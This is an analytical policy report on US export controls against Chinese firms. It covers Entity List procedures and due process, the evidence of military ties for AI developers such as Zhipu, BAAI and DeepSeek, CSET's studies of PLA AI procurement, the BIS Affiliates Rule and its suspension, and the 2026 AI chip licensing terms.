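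The law on constitutional challenges is less settled. Changji Esquel's lawsuit included a due-process claim, but the D.C. Circuit did not decide it because the company did not rely on it when asking for an injunction. The Hesai ruling of August 2026 gives a listed company a better argument for advance notice, but the company would still have to show that it has constitutional rights. In its terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit has denied due-process protection to foreign organizations with no property or presence in the United States. Many companies on the Entity List do not operate there, whereas every company on the 1260H list is supposed to.

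Moloney thinks *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that required judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, could offer another way to challenge listings. Moloney expects more challenges to BIS's use of "national security" but thinks courts will probably uphold it. The decision may matter even less than Moloney expects, because the Supreme Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions do not apply to Entity List decisions, and *Changji Esquel* already required a much clearer violation than a mistaken interpretation.

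### Secrecy, speed and better reasons

The case for acting without warning is strongest against small trading companies that exist to get around export controls. Such a company could place one last order as soon as BIS warned it, then reopen under another name. BIS lists some addresses without company names because the names at those addresses keep changing. Disclosing all the evidence could also reveal how investigators trace components or who is informing on a network, and much of the information BIS gathers is confidential by law.

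Arrow, by contrast, was publicly traded, had an American parent and could not plausibly disappear. BIS might have distinguished the copycat from the real business through a few days of correspondence before the listing, since nine days of discussion afterward were enough to get the restrictions lifted. BIS could keep surprise listings for companies likely to evade them and give the rest a short warning, much as the D.C. Circuit required of the Pentagon in Hesai's case. It could temporarily require licenses while it heard the company's answer, to prevent stockpiling.

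Moloney's more modest proposal would not require advance notice. BIS would explain "with particularity" why a company's activities threaten national security, cite the part of the statute it relies on, and identify the agency whose concerns led to the listing. It would also report to Congress, hire more staff, and replace the 30-day period with a realistic one. Moloney models the proposal on the government committee that reviews foreign investments, which has given companies a factual basis for its concerns since a 2014 court ruling on due process.

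Giving companies the specific facts behind their listing would help honest companies most. BIS could have told Arrow which components it had traced and roughly when they were sold, without revealing an informant, and Arrow could have searched its records for those sales. The same details would show a guilty company which of its channels investigators had found, so BIS would sometimes need to withhold them. But they would also help exporters, who now have only a vague mention of diversion to guide them when they screen customers that are not on the list.

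Moloney's main argument for giving better reasons is that they would protect BIS from unfriendly judges. After *Changji Esquel*, that threat is not very serious, so BIS has little legal incentive to adopt the proposal voluntarily. Congress could require it, but the Pentagon's one-sentence justifications in June 2026 show that a duty to give reasons achieves little by itself.

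## AI developers on the Entity List and the evidence of their military work

BIS has put several of China's best-known AI developers on the Entity List, usually with one sentence of explanation for a group of companies. Courts generally will not check the facts behind an entry, so outsiders can test these explanations only against public evidence.

| Developer | Listed | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
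| SenseTime | October 2019 | Surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| Zhipu | January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernization through AI research |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | March 2025 | Developing AI, supercomputers or AI chips for customers close to China's military industry |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | March 2025 | The same sentence as for BAAI |

### The stated reasons and the replies

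BIS listed the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and police agencies in Xinjiang. It accused them of taking part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime said it was deeply disappointed, obeyed the law wherever it operated, and had been developing a code of ethics for AI.

SenseTime was put on the Entity List over accusations of involvement in repression, not work for the PLA. A chip exporter who treats the list as a list of army suppliers would therefore misread the entry, although preventing repression may be a good enough reason to refuse the sale. The Pentagon later put SenseTime on its 1260H list, but for ties to China's industry ministry and state shareholding agency. Exporters consult both lists. SenseTime may do military work, but neither the Commerce Department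 nor the Pentagon has published a reason for listing it that describes any.

Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, develops the GLM family of language models. BIS accused it and several subsidiaries of advancing China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. "Integrating" suggests the research ended up in a military system, but BIS did not name a system, contract or military unit. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said the decision would have little effect on its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models itself. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether Zhipu works for the PLA.

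In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China made a more specific allegation in a joint report with an annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". The public annex is at most about a page long, since the next annex begins on the same page, and a classified annex follows. Because the report was published 22 months after January 2025, it cannot show what BIS knew about Zhipu at that time.

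BAAI is a research institute that releases many of its models for anyone to use. OODA Loop's *China’s AI ambitions curbed as US cracks down on military-linked tech firms* quotes BIS's reason for listing it and 11 other organizations. BIS said they were developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese customers "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". This accusation links BAAI to military industry only through its customers, and many Chinese universities and telephone companies have ties to that industry.

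BAAI said it was a private, nonprofit institute, called the decision baseless and asked BIS to withdraw it. Its nonprofit status is a weak defense, since several nonprofit Chinese universities do weapons research. It is more relevant that BAAI publishes its models, because a defense company could use one without BAAI having developed it "for" that company. BIS did not say whether it had evidence of more than such use.

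The case against the Inspur subsidiaries is easier to understand. Inspur buys AI chips and sells them to customers inside its servers. BIS had already listed the parent company, Inspur Group, in March 2023 for acquiring American technology to support China's military modernization. Subsidiaries that could still buy chips would have been an obvious way around that restriction, even if BIS had no new evidence of military sales. China's foreign ministry condemned all the March 2025 listings, including Inspur's, as an abuse of export controls.

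In September 2025, BIS added a broad range of Chinese technology companies that allegedly cooperated with the PLA to the Entity List, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). BIS made another round of additions in October, then stopped. By mid-June 2026 the pause was the longest in more than a decade, according to a researcher quoted in 齐 (2026), *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. DeepSeek was among the companies the US government had held off on listing.

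### DeepSeek: allegations without a listing

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou whose R1 model surprised the American AI industry in January 2025. US officials and members of Congress have since made many accusations against it, only some of which concern the Chinese military.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China, shaped its answers to suit the Communist Party, probably copied capabilities from American models and used Nvidia chips covered by export controls. These allegations could justify several kinds of restriction, but none of them would show that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

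In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also accused the company of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, not the more powerful H100s the official had mentioned.

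The claim that DeepSeek provided services to PLA institutions is the most important of these because it concerns DeepSeek's own conduct, but the official did not publish a contract or name an institution. The 150 mentions are easier to check, since many procurement records are public. They are much weaker evidence, though, because a PLA unit can ask for a product based on DeepSeek's models without dealing with DeepSeek.

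In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, complained that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently in 2024 and that the PLA had later used DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped. A careful supplier screening DeepSeek at the time would probably have cleared it.

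The interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but according to Stan, it is one of more than 100 companies whose listings the administration held back. Collins (2026) gives the alleged ground in its headline, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. The committee has not published its finding or the facts behind it. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that BIS had listed DeepSeek.

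The delay in listing DeepSeek is poor evidence that the case against it was weak, because Reuters' sources attributed the delay to diplomacy. The committee's approval is not strong evidence of military work either, because the Entity List's criteria are broad enough that the committee could have approved the listing solely because DeepSeek evaded chip controls.

China's foreign ministry also treated the decision as a diplomatic matter. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and urged it to stop politicizing trade and technology.

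The government has acted against DeepSeek in another way. On July 24, 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though it did not publish the order until October. The ban also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the reasons:

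- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies broad access to private companies' infrastructure;
- the company collects personal information, and officials' prompts could reveal sensitive facts about government programs;
- the models might contain malware or other security flaws;
- outside researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

DHS mentioned no military work. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes that DHS also did not say that DeepSeek had leaked federal data or that Chinese authorities had obtained any. DHS's sources included DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a security company's analysis of the app and a House Select Committee report. The privacy policy is good evidence that DeepSeek stores data in China. The congressional report adds little unless the committee's evidence is sound.

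In September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of *malicious distillation*, which means training their own models on the answers of American models without permission. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Distillation may well harm American companies and help China catch up, but a company that sells only to civilians would have the same commercial reason to do it.

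### When an army downloads a model

DeepSeek's case shows why military use of an AI model is uncertain evidence about its developer. The company publishes its main models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a standard software license that does not prohibit military use.

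Suppose a PLA logistics unit issues a tender for a system that can answer questions about its maintenance manuals, and the tender specifies a DeepSeek model. A software company in Chengdu wins the contract, downloads the weights and installs the system on the unit's closed network. The tender, any amendment and the award notice might all mention DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek has sold nothing and may not know the system exists. More than 150 such mentions could accumulate without DeepSeek receiving any contracts.

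The public record suggests that many sales go through other companies. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes private companies, not state-owned enterprises, as the leading winners of PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. It also describes papers in which military researchers discuss possible uses for DeepSeek's models, and pilot projects for some of those uses. This is convincing evidence that the PLA uses the models and a good reason to think that progress at DeepSeek helps the PLA, but it does not establish that DeepSeek took part.

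Militaries can also use American developers' models without permission. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had used a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorized the project. The project was not treated as evidence that Meta was a Chinese military supplier.

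More direct evidence against DeepSeek would be an award notice naming it as the contractor or a subcontractor, a payment from a PLA unit, DeepSeek engineers working at a military installation, or an unreleased special version of a model. Each of these would require a decision by DeepSeek. The State Department's claim about technology services may rest on such evidence, but the public cannot tell.

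If the PLA can download whatever DeepSeek publishes, giving DeepSeek more chips may strengthen the PLA, regardless of the company's intentions and even if it has never had contact with the military. This is a serious argument for limiting DeepSeek's compute, but it applies to every Chinese developer that releases capable models, so it does not support labeling DeepSeek in particular as military-linked.

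### Reading patents, papers and company records

Researchers outside government look for military ties in several other kinds of public records. These records are most useful together because they fail in different ways.

A patent can show that an organization worked on a problem and when. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for CSET, note that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation holds patents related to drone swarms and air combat algorithms. Patents on such explicit subjects are good evidence of military research, but they do not show that anyone built the system or sold it to the PLA. Applicants also tend to claim as many uses as they can, so a patent on recognizing objects in blurred photographs may mention battlefield reconnaissance even if the inventor intended the method for sorting parcels.

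Co-authored papers can connect a company's staff to a military laboratory. Their subject matters, since a paper written with a PLA hospital may be about cancer. A long series of papers on missile guidance would be stronger evidence. Researchers looking for these links can also confuse people who share a common Chinese name, or count a former student's old affiliation as a current partnership. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had co-authored AI papers with academics at a university run by China's military, so a standard based on co-authorship alone would label Microsoft military-linked.

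Company registers list shareholders, directors and subsidiaries, which helps to reveal a state owner or two companies with the same management. An ownership claim also depends on correct arithmetic, as the Pentagon's misreading of WuXi AppTec's 5.32 percent figure showed. Registers may be out of date or give only the nominal owner.

iFlytek Digital illustrates what a register can miss. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of the companies BIS listed with SenseTime in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues found that the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. A search for iFlytek's current subsidiaries would not find the company, although it still has close links to its former parent.

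Lists of civilian government awards are the least informative of these records. A "Little Giant" title shows that officials think well of a manufacturer, and perhaps that it receives subsidies. A prize for military technology would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the citation describes the winning project. Researchers who count both as "state awards" miss this difference in the strength of the evidence.

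Procurement notices usually provide the best evidence, because a military buyer names the company and the product. But the PLA keeps sensitive purchases secret, and the titles of public contracts can be vague. McFaul and colleagues mention a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", which could help a commander choose targets or help a depot manager order tires. A notice may also name only the main contractor, not the company whose software or chips the contractor uses.

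### The Chinese military's AI contracts

CSET has used procurement records in two large studies of the PLA's AI suppliers. The earlier one, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined 343 contracts for AI equipment, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. CSET estimated that 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomous systems.

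The researchers identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, rather than the state-owned companies that had traditionally armed the PLA. Fewer than 8 percent of the suppliers, at most 21, were on the Entity List.

McFaul and colleagues studied a later and larger sample of 2,857 award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find notices related to AI, then used language models to extract the winners, bids and prices. They checked a subset by hand. They defined AI-related work broadly, to include autonomous vehicles, translation software, logistics systems and virtual reality.

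3,789 organizations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent where the subsidiary's website named one, then looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", their term for companies that did not report state ownership. The figures below come from the contracts with published prices, and the shares are calculated from the study's totals.

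| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The 243 nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the suppliers in the closer analysis and won 764 contracts, but the table shows that they received only about a quarter of the money. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were traditional suppliers, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions affiliated with the defense sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation led the state-owned enterprises with 90 contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, won 33.

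Among the nontraditional vendors, only iFlytek Digital won as many as 20 contracts. BIS had listed its former parent on human-rights grounds, over surveillance in Xinjiang, without mentioning the PLA. The people involved also had a military business, but an exporter could not have learned that from the stated reason for the listing.

The private companies seemed able to compete. They won 61 percent of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, compared with 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. Both rates are inflated, however, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders.

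The study probably captures only a small part of the PLA's spending on AI. It excludes classified purchases, and the notices with prices total just $535.5 million over two years. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing. Between May and December, the number of notices rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent. The researchers warn that their sample may not represent all of the PLA's AI purchases. If secret contracts go mostly to trusted state-owned companies, private companies' role will look larger in the public notices than it is.

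The researchers relied on what companies said about their own ownership, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties. This matters less for the study's main finding, because a company with a PLA contract is a military supplier regardless of who owns it.

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes later work by CSET researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who analyzed thousands of public PLA procurement requests from a three-year period. The requests covered unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, ship tracking, drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes. They are better evidence of the PLA's intentions than of its abilities, because a unit can request a system that no supplier manages to deliver. They also don't identify the eventual suppliers, so they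 can't be used to update the figures on which suppliers the US government has listed.

### Suppliers missing from the lists

McFaul and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not subject to US sanctions. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that fewer than 8 percent of suppliers were on the Entity List. The two results can't show a trend, however, because the 2021 figure covered every type of supplier and only that list, while the later statement excludes state-owned enterprises, several of which the US government has listed.

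An unlisted supplier is not necessarily one that BIS should have listed. It may have sold a PLA unit one training simulator and have no need for American technology. Chinese companies may also bid for small military contracts because registered suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation, and because a public contract may lead to more profitable work that the PLA does not advertise. Still, a published award for military AI is the kind of specific, articulable fact that the Entity List's test requires. For many of these suppliers, the evidence is better than anything BIS has published about Zhipu or BAAI.

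The license rule for unlisted military end users could still stop some sales to these suppliers, but only if the exporter discovers the military work. Exporters would miss most of the companies in CSET's data if they checked only the lists, but they might find them by also searching Chinese procurement notices.

Adding the 243 nontraditional vendors to the Entity List would take a long time at the pace of recent years. BIS listed 12 organizations in the March 2025 batch that included BAAI, and it would need about 20 batches of that size to cover the vendors, even if none of them changed its name or owners in the meantime. More than 1,200 other organizations also won contracts. In CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI*, McFaul says the range of technologies in the data shows how limited America's ability is to constrain China's military modernization. Bresnick worries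 that Washington will turn to a "sledgehammer approach" because it is easy.

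## The Affiliates Rule: restricting companies by who owns them

For two years after BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List, the listing required a license for shipments to the parent but not to six subsidiaries that BIS had not yet listed. At that time, a listing covered the named company and any branches in the same country that were legally part of it, but not legally separate companies, even those it wholly owned.

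This gave listed companies an easy way to keep buying. A company can set up a new subsidiary quickly, while BIS has to discover it, put it to a committee vote and publish a rule. The Wire China reports that Huawei alone had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List in the summer of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap for all listed companies at once with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. It restricts any foreign company if parties on the Entity List, the MEU List or certain parts of the Treasury's main sanctions list own 50 percent or more of it. Indirect stakes count, and so do the combined stakes of unrelated owners. The affiliate inherits the strictest restrictions that apply to any of those owners. In its press release,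 *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS said it was closing "a significant loophole".

### How the percentages add up

Suppose two listed companies, A and B, own 30 percent and 25 percent of company X. The rule covers X because their combined stake is 55 percent. If X owns 60 percent of company Y, the rule covers Y too, although A and B together have only a 33 percent economic interest in it (60% × 55%).

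BIS does not multiply the percentages down the chain. It asks at each level whether restricted owners hold at least half of the company. If they do, BIS treats that company as restricted and counts the whole of any stake it holds in the next one. The law firm Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares this to a light switch, which is either on or off. The method can catch companies in which a listed party has a small interest and miss others in which it has a large one. A and B are the only listed companies in these examples:

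| Who owns what | Listed companies' economic interest | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30% of X, and B owns 25% | 55% of X | Yes |
| X owns 60% of Y | 33% of Y | Yes |
| A owns 50% of M, which owns 50% of N | 25% of N | Yes, to both M and N |
| A owns 49% of P and 40% of Q; P owns the other 60% of Q | 69.4% of Q | Probably not |

In the last case, P falls just below the threshold, so its stake in Q does not count, leaving only A's direct 40 percent. The Treasury applies its own ownership rule this way, and Davis Polk expects BIS to do the same.

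Counting whole stakes makes sense if the aim is to find out who controls a company. With 60 percent of Y, X can usually direct it, no matter how many shareholders X has. The assumption that A and B will act together to direct X is weaker. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, objected that the rule covers a joint venture in which two unrelated listed companies hold 30 percent each and neither has control. The rule does not automatically cover a company in which a listed party holds 49 percent and has special rights that let it run the company, although that company may be more likely than the joint venture to pass goods on.

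A very small stake can also determine how strict the restrictions are. In an example from the law firm Baker McKenzie, an Entity List party owns 2 percent of a company and an MEU List party owns 48 percent, so the whole company is subject to the stricter Entity List restrictions. Similarly, if one owner's listing has a footnote that extends controls to foreign-made goods, the footnote applies to the affiliate however small that owner's share.

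Even specialists can miscalculate ownership. In its comments to BIS, the US-China Business Council multiplied the stakes down a chain of companies and got 42.5 percent, which is below the threshold. BIS's method gives 55 percent for the same company. An exporter who made the same mistake would ship to a restricted customer without a license.

### Ownership records instead of conduct

The End-User Review Committee needs specific facts suggesting that a company is a risk before listing it by name. The Affiliates Rule restricts unlisted companies based on ownership alone, because BIS presumes that they might divert goods to their listed owners. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that this presumption had replaced the old requirement for facts.

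The presumption is more reasonable for some subsidiaries than for others. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) describes Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company whose majority owner, Beijing BDStar, is on the Entity List. Since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Harxon has sent Russian buyers more than 60 shipments of goods on a list of items that Western governments most want to keep from Russia. Kharon found that unlisted subsidiaries of another listed company, the engineering-software firm Shanghai Suochen, had themselves sold to the PLA. The rule saved BIS the time of listing these companies individually, which it could probably have done based on their own records.

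Sayari's other example is Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador owned 51 percent by China's Fiberhome and 49 percent by an Ecuadorian-owned firm. BIS listed Fiberhome in 2020 over surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Latamfiberhome therefore came under the same restrictions as its parent, without any finding that it had taken part in surveillance, worked for an army or diverted anything. Sayari and Kharon sell ownership data to exporters, so they have an interest in showing that hidden affiliates are common. Their examples also don't establish whether most affiliates resemble Harxon or Latamfiberhome.

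BIS left the Unverified List out of the Affiliates Rule, accepting in that case that a parent's record may not apply to its subsidiaries. Companies go on that list when BIS cannot complete an inspection, which might not be true of their affiliates. An Entity List company's affiliates might not have done anything to meet the Entity List's test either. But the Entity List also covers future risk, and a majority owner can usually tell a subsidiary to hand over what it buys.

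### Who has to find the owners

The Affiliates Rule made exporters responsible for identifying the companies it covers. The government's combined screening list, which exporters had used to check names, no longer included every covered company. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, the exporter must find out how much. If it cannot, it needs a license unless an exception applies, so missing records count against the customer.

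BIS said it could hold exporters strictly liable under the rule, meaning it would not have to prove that they knew of a listed owner, although it considers knowledge when setting penalties.

BIS anticipated complaints about the burden, saying that exporters should already be doing similar checks for the Treasury's 50 percent rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association answered that the Treasury's rule mainly binds Americans, while export controls still apply to goods when foreign companies resell them. A Malaysian distributor reselling American chips to a factory in Vietnam might therefore have to investigate the factory's owners even if no American took part in the sale.

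The information may also be impossible to get. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that no screening tool has complete ownership data. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, different tools use different data, so two exporters could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer. The association also says that some countries might treat an investigation of possible military ties as espionage.

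The US-China Business Council proposed letting an exporter rely for a year on official registry extracts, a report from a reputable data provider and a sworn statement from the customer, as long as nothing contradicted them. This would protect careful exporters, but a front company could easily sign a false statement. A public BIS list of known affiliates would help more, but BIS said only that it might provide guidance on particular companies.

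Ownership is easier to check than the "indirect affiliation" that the Pentagon alleges against Tencent. But a compliance officer could still misread an ownership percentage, as the Pentagon did with WuXi, and because the decision is private, the customer might never learn why its order was refused.

### How many companies, and how an error spreads

WireScreen (2025), another seller of ownership data, counted more than 20,000 Chinese companies that the rule would cover, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. The larger figure includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so fewer could buy anything. The Sun Malaysia cites Kharon's estimate of thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, including hundreds in the European Union and Britain. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought the total might be in the tens of thousands.

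BIS expected 245 additional license applications a year. If WireScreen's figure is roughly right, that is about one application for every 80 Chinese affiliates. Many affiliates may buy nothing that needs a license, but exporters may also drop customers rather than apply. The US-China Business Council reported that its members had paused shipments while trying to verify ownership.

A mistaken listing also restricts the listed company's subsidiaries. WireScreen found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active majority-owned subsidiary, so the affiliates are concentrated in a few hundred corporate groups. The number of businesses restricted by one mistake could therefore range from one, for a small trading company, to dozens, for a conglomerate.

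The Affiliates Rule was in force when BIS listed Arrow China, so the restrictions also applied to any foreign company at least half owned by Arrow China until BIS lifted them nine days later. Such a subsidiary would have had little chance of answering the accusation about drone parts, because BIS had made it against the parent.

An affiliate can ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry, which the committee can do only by unanimous vote. BIS expected 35 such requests a year. The affiliate has to show that it poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its owner, but doesn't have to prove that the owner's listing was a mistake. The US-China Business Council asked BIS to say what evidence would be enough, such as proof that the affiliate operates independently.

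### The case for a narrower rule

In the US-China Business Council's most persuasive example of overreach, exporters stopped shipping supplies to Chinese civilian hospitals with military designations when they could not establish who owned the hospitals and had to wait for licenses. The council suggested limiting the rule to goods already on the Commerce Department's control list, which would exempt many ordinary products. Advanced AI chips are on that list, so this change would only slightly weaken the rule's effect on compute.

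The council also wanted BIS to go back to naming risky affiliates individually, and argued that this "ensures due process". That overstates the protection, since BIS gives companies no notice before putting them on the Entity List. But individual listings would at least require the committee to have some facts about each affiliate. BIS responds that it named affiliates individually for years, and listed companies kept creating new ones.

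Owners could also avoid the Affiliates Rule by reducing their stake to 49 percent, as the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out. BIS treats a "significant" minority stake as a warning sign, and exporters may not supply a company they know to be acting as a front. But BIS did not say how large a stake must be to count as significant, so exporters have little guidance on the companies most likely to have restructured to escape the rule.

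### Suspended for a trade deal

The rule was in effect for six weeks. Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Kharon quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States would suspend the rule for a year "in return for the suspension" of China's new licensing regime for rare earths. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension in the same deal as Chinese purchases of American soybeans and controls on chemicals used to make fentanyl.

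The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the agreement through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), effective November 10. BIS did not find that affiliates had become less likely to divert goods or consider the public comments on the rule. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension also covers affiliates of listed companies outside China. A listed Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai could therefore benefit, even though the agreement was about Chinese rare earths.

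BIS had scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, and said it would keep evaluating the security interests in the meantime. On September 23, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their truce to January 10, 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the rule's return to the same date. BIS reported no results from its evaluation and again put off addressing the public comments.

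One of Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries could therefore have been outside the Entity List restrictions in early September 2025, subject to them in October and outside them again by mid-November, without changing anything it did. An exporter cannot treat the subsidiary's status on any of those dates as evidence of how dangerous it was. A government may reasonably accept some diversion to secure minerals its industries need, so the suspension does not prove that the risk was imaginary. Separate controls still limited these subsidiaries' purchases of advanced chips during the suspension, because those controls depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

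The lack of company-specific evidence probably made the rule easier to give up in negotiations. BIS could suspend restrictions on thousands of companies with one notice because it had no findings about them to withdraw. If it had listed Huawei's 131 subsidiaries by name, the usual procedure would have required a unanimous vote to remove each one. But diplomacy can also affect decisions about individual companies, as the delay in listing DeepSeek showed.

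### China's lists of American companies

China also agreed in the October 2025 deal to suspend or remove restrictions on named companies. In April 2025 it had put 11 American entities on its unreliable entity list, which barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. It had put another 16 on an export control list, which barred Chinese suppliers from sending them goods with both civilian and military uses. The White House described such listings as retaliation.

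On November 9, 2026, the day BIS's extension took effect, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspensions of restrictions on American companies for two months. The ministry said both decisions were part of carrying out the agreement with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It cited no change in the companies' behavior. Chinese businesses still have to apply for permission to deal with them.

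*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes these suspensions alongside pauses in tariffs and port fees. Chinese experts in the article urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, although China had just extended the suspension of its own company listings as part of the same deal.

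## AI chip and remote-access rules: military end use or headquarters

The separate controls on advanced AI chips, which stayed in force while the Affiliates Rule was suspended, combine three tests of a buyer:

- whether it, or another party to the sale, is on a restricted list;
- whether the chips are for a military end use or a military end user;
- whether the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

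The tests can give different answers about the same customer, as four invented buyers show.

| Buyer | On the Entity List? | Military use? | Headquarters in an embargoed country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop in Hangzhou training a shopping assistant | No | No | Yes |
| Software company in Chengdu building target recognition for the PLA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turkish distributor that BIS listed for reselling electronics | Yes | Unknown | No |
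| Dubai company secretly running AI models for the PLA | No | Yes | No |

A name check would flag only the Turkish distributor. A military end-use rule would cover the companies in Chengdu and Dubai, but the seller would first have to find out what they do. A headquarters rule would flag the Chengdu company without any investigation of its work, but it would also flag the online shop and miss the company in Dubai.

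### What the exporter has to know

In the US export regulations, a military end use means building an item into weapons or other military equipment, or using it to develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Using chips to train a missile's target-recognition system clearly qualifies. A seller doesn't need to determine how the chips will be used if the buyer is the PLA, because the PLA is a military end user. But if the buyer is a commercial cloud company, whether the end use is military depends on what the company's customers do with the chips, and the seller may never meet those customers.

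The rule applies if the exporter has "knowledge" of the military use or user when it ships. Knowledge includes awareness that a military use or user is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. For example, an exporter that learns its customer shares an office with a PLA institute can't protect itself by not asking why. But an exporter that makes reasonable inquiries and finds nothing does not have knowledge, even if the customer turns out to work for the PLA.

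The End-User Review Committee can list a company over a fairly small chance of military use, but an exporter who sees the same chance is probably not aware of a "high probability" of military use. The committee may also have intelligence reports, while the exporter has an order form, the customer's website and perhaps a commercial database. Exporters can therefore lawfully sell to buyers that the committee would have listed if it had reviewed them, including some of the unlisted PLA suppliers in CSET's data.

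A chip's use can also change after the sale. A cluster sold for a shopping assistant can train a drone-control model the following week, and its owner can rent it to strangers by the hour.

### The 2026 terms for selling Nvidia chips to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its *total processing performance* (TPP) is below 21,000.

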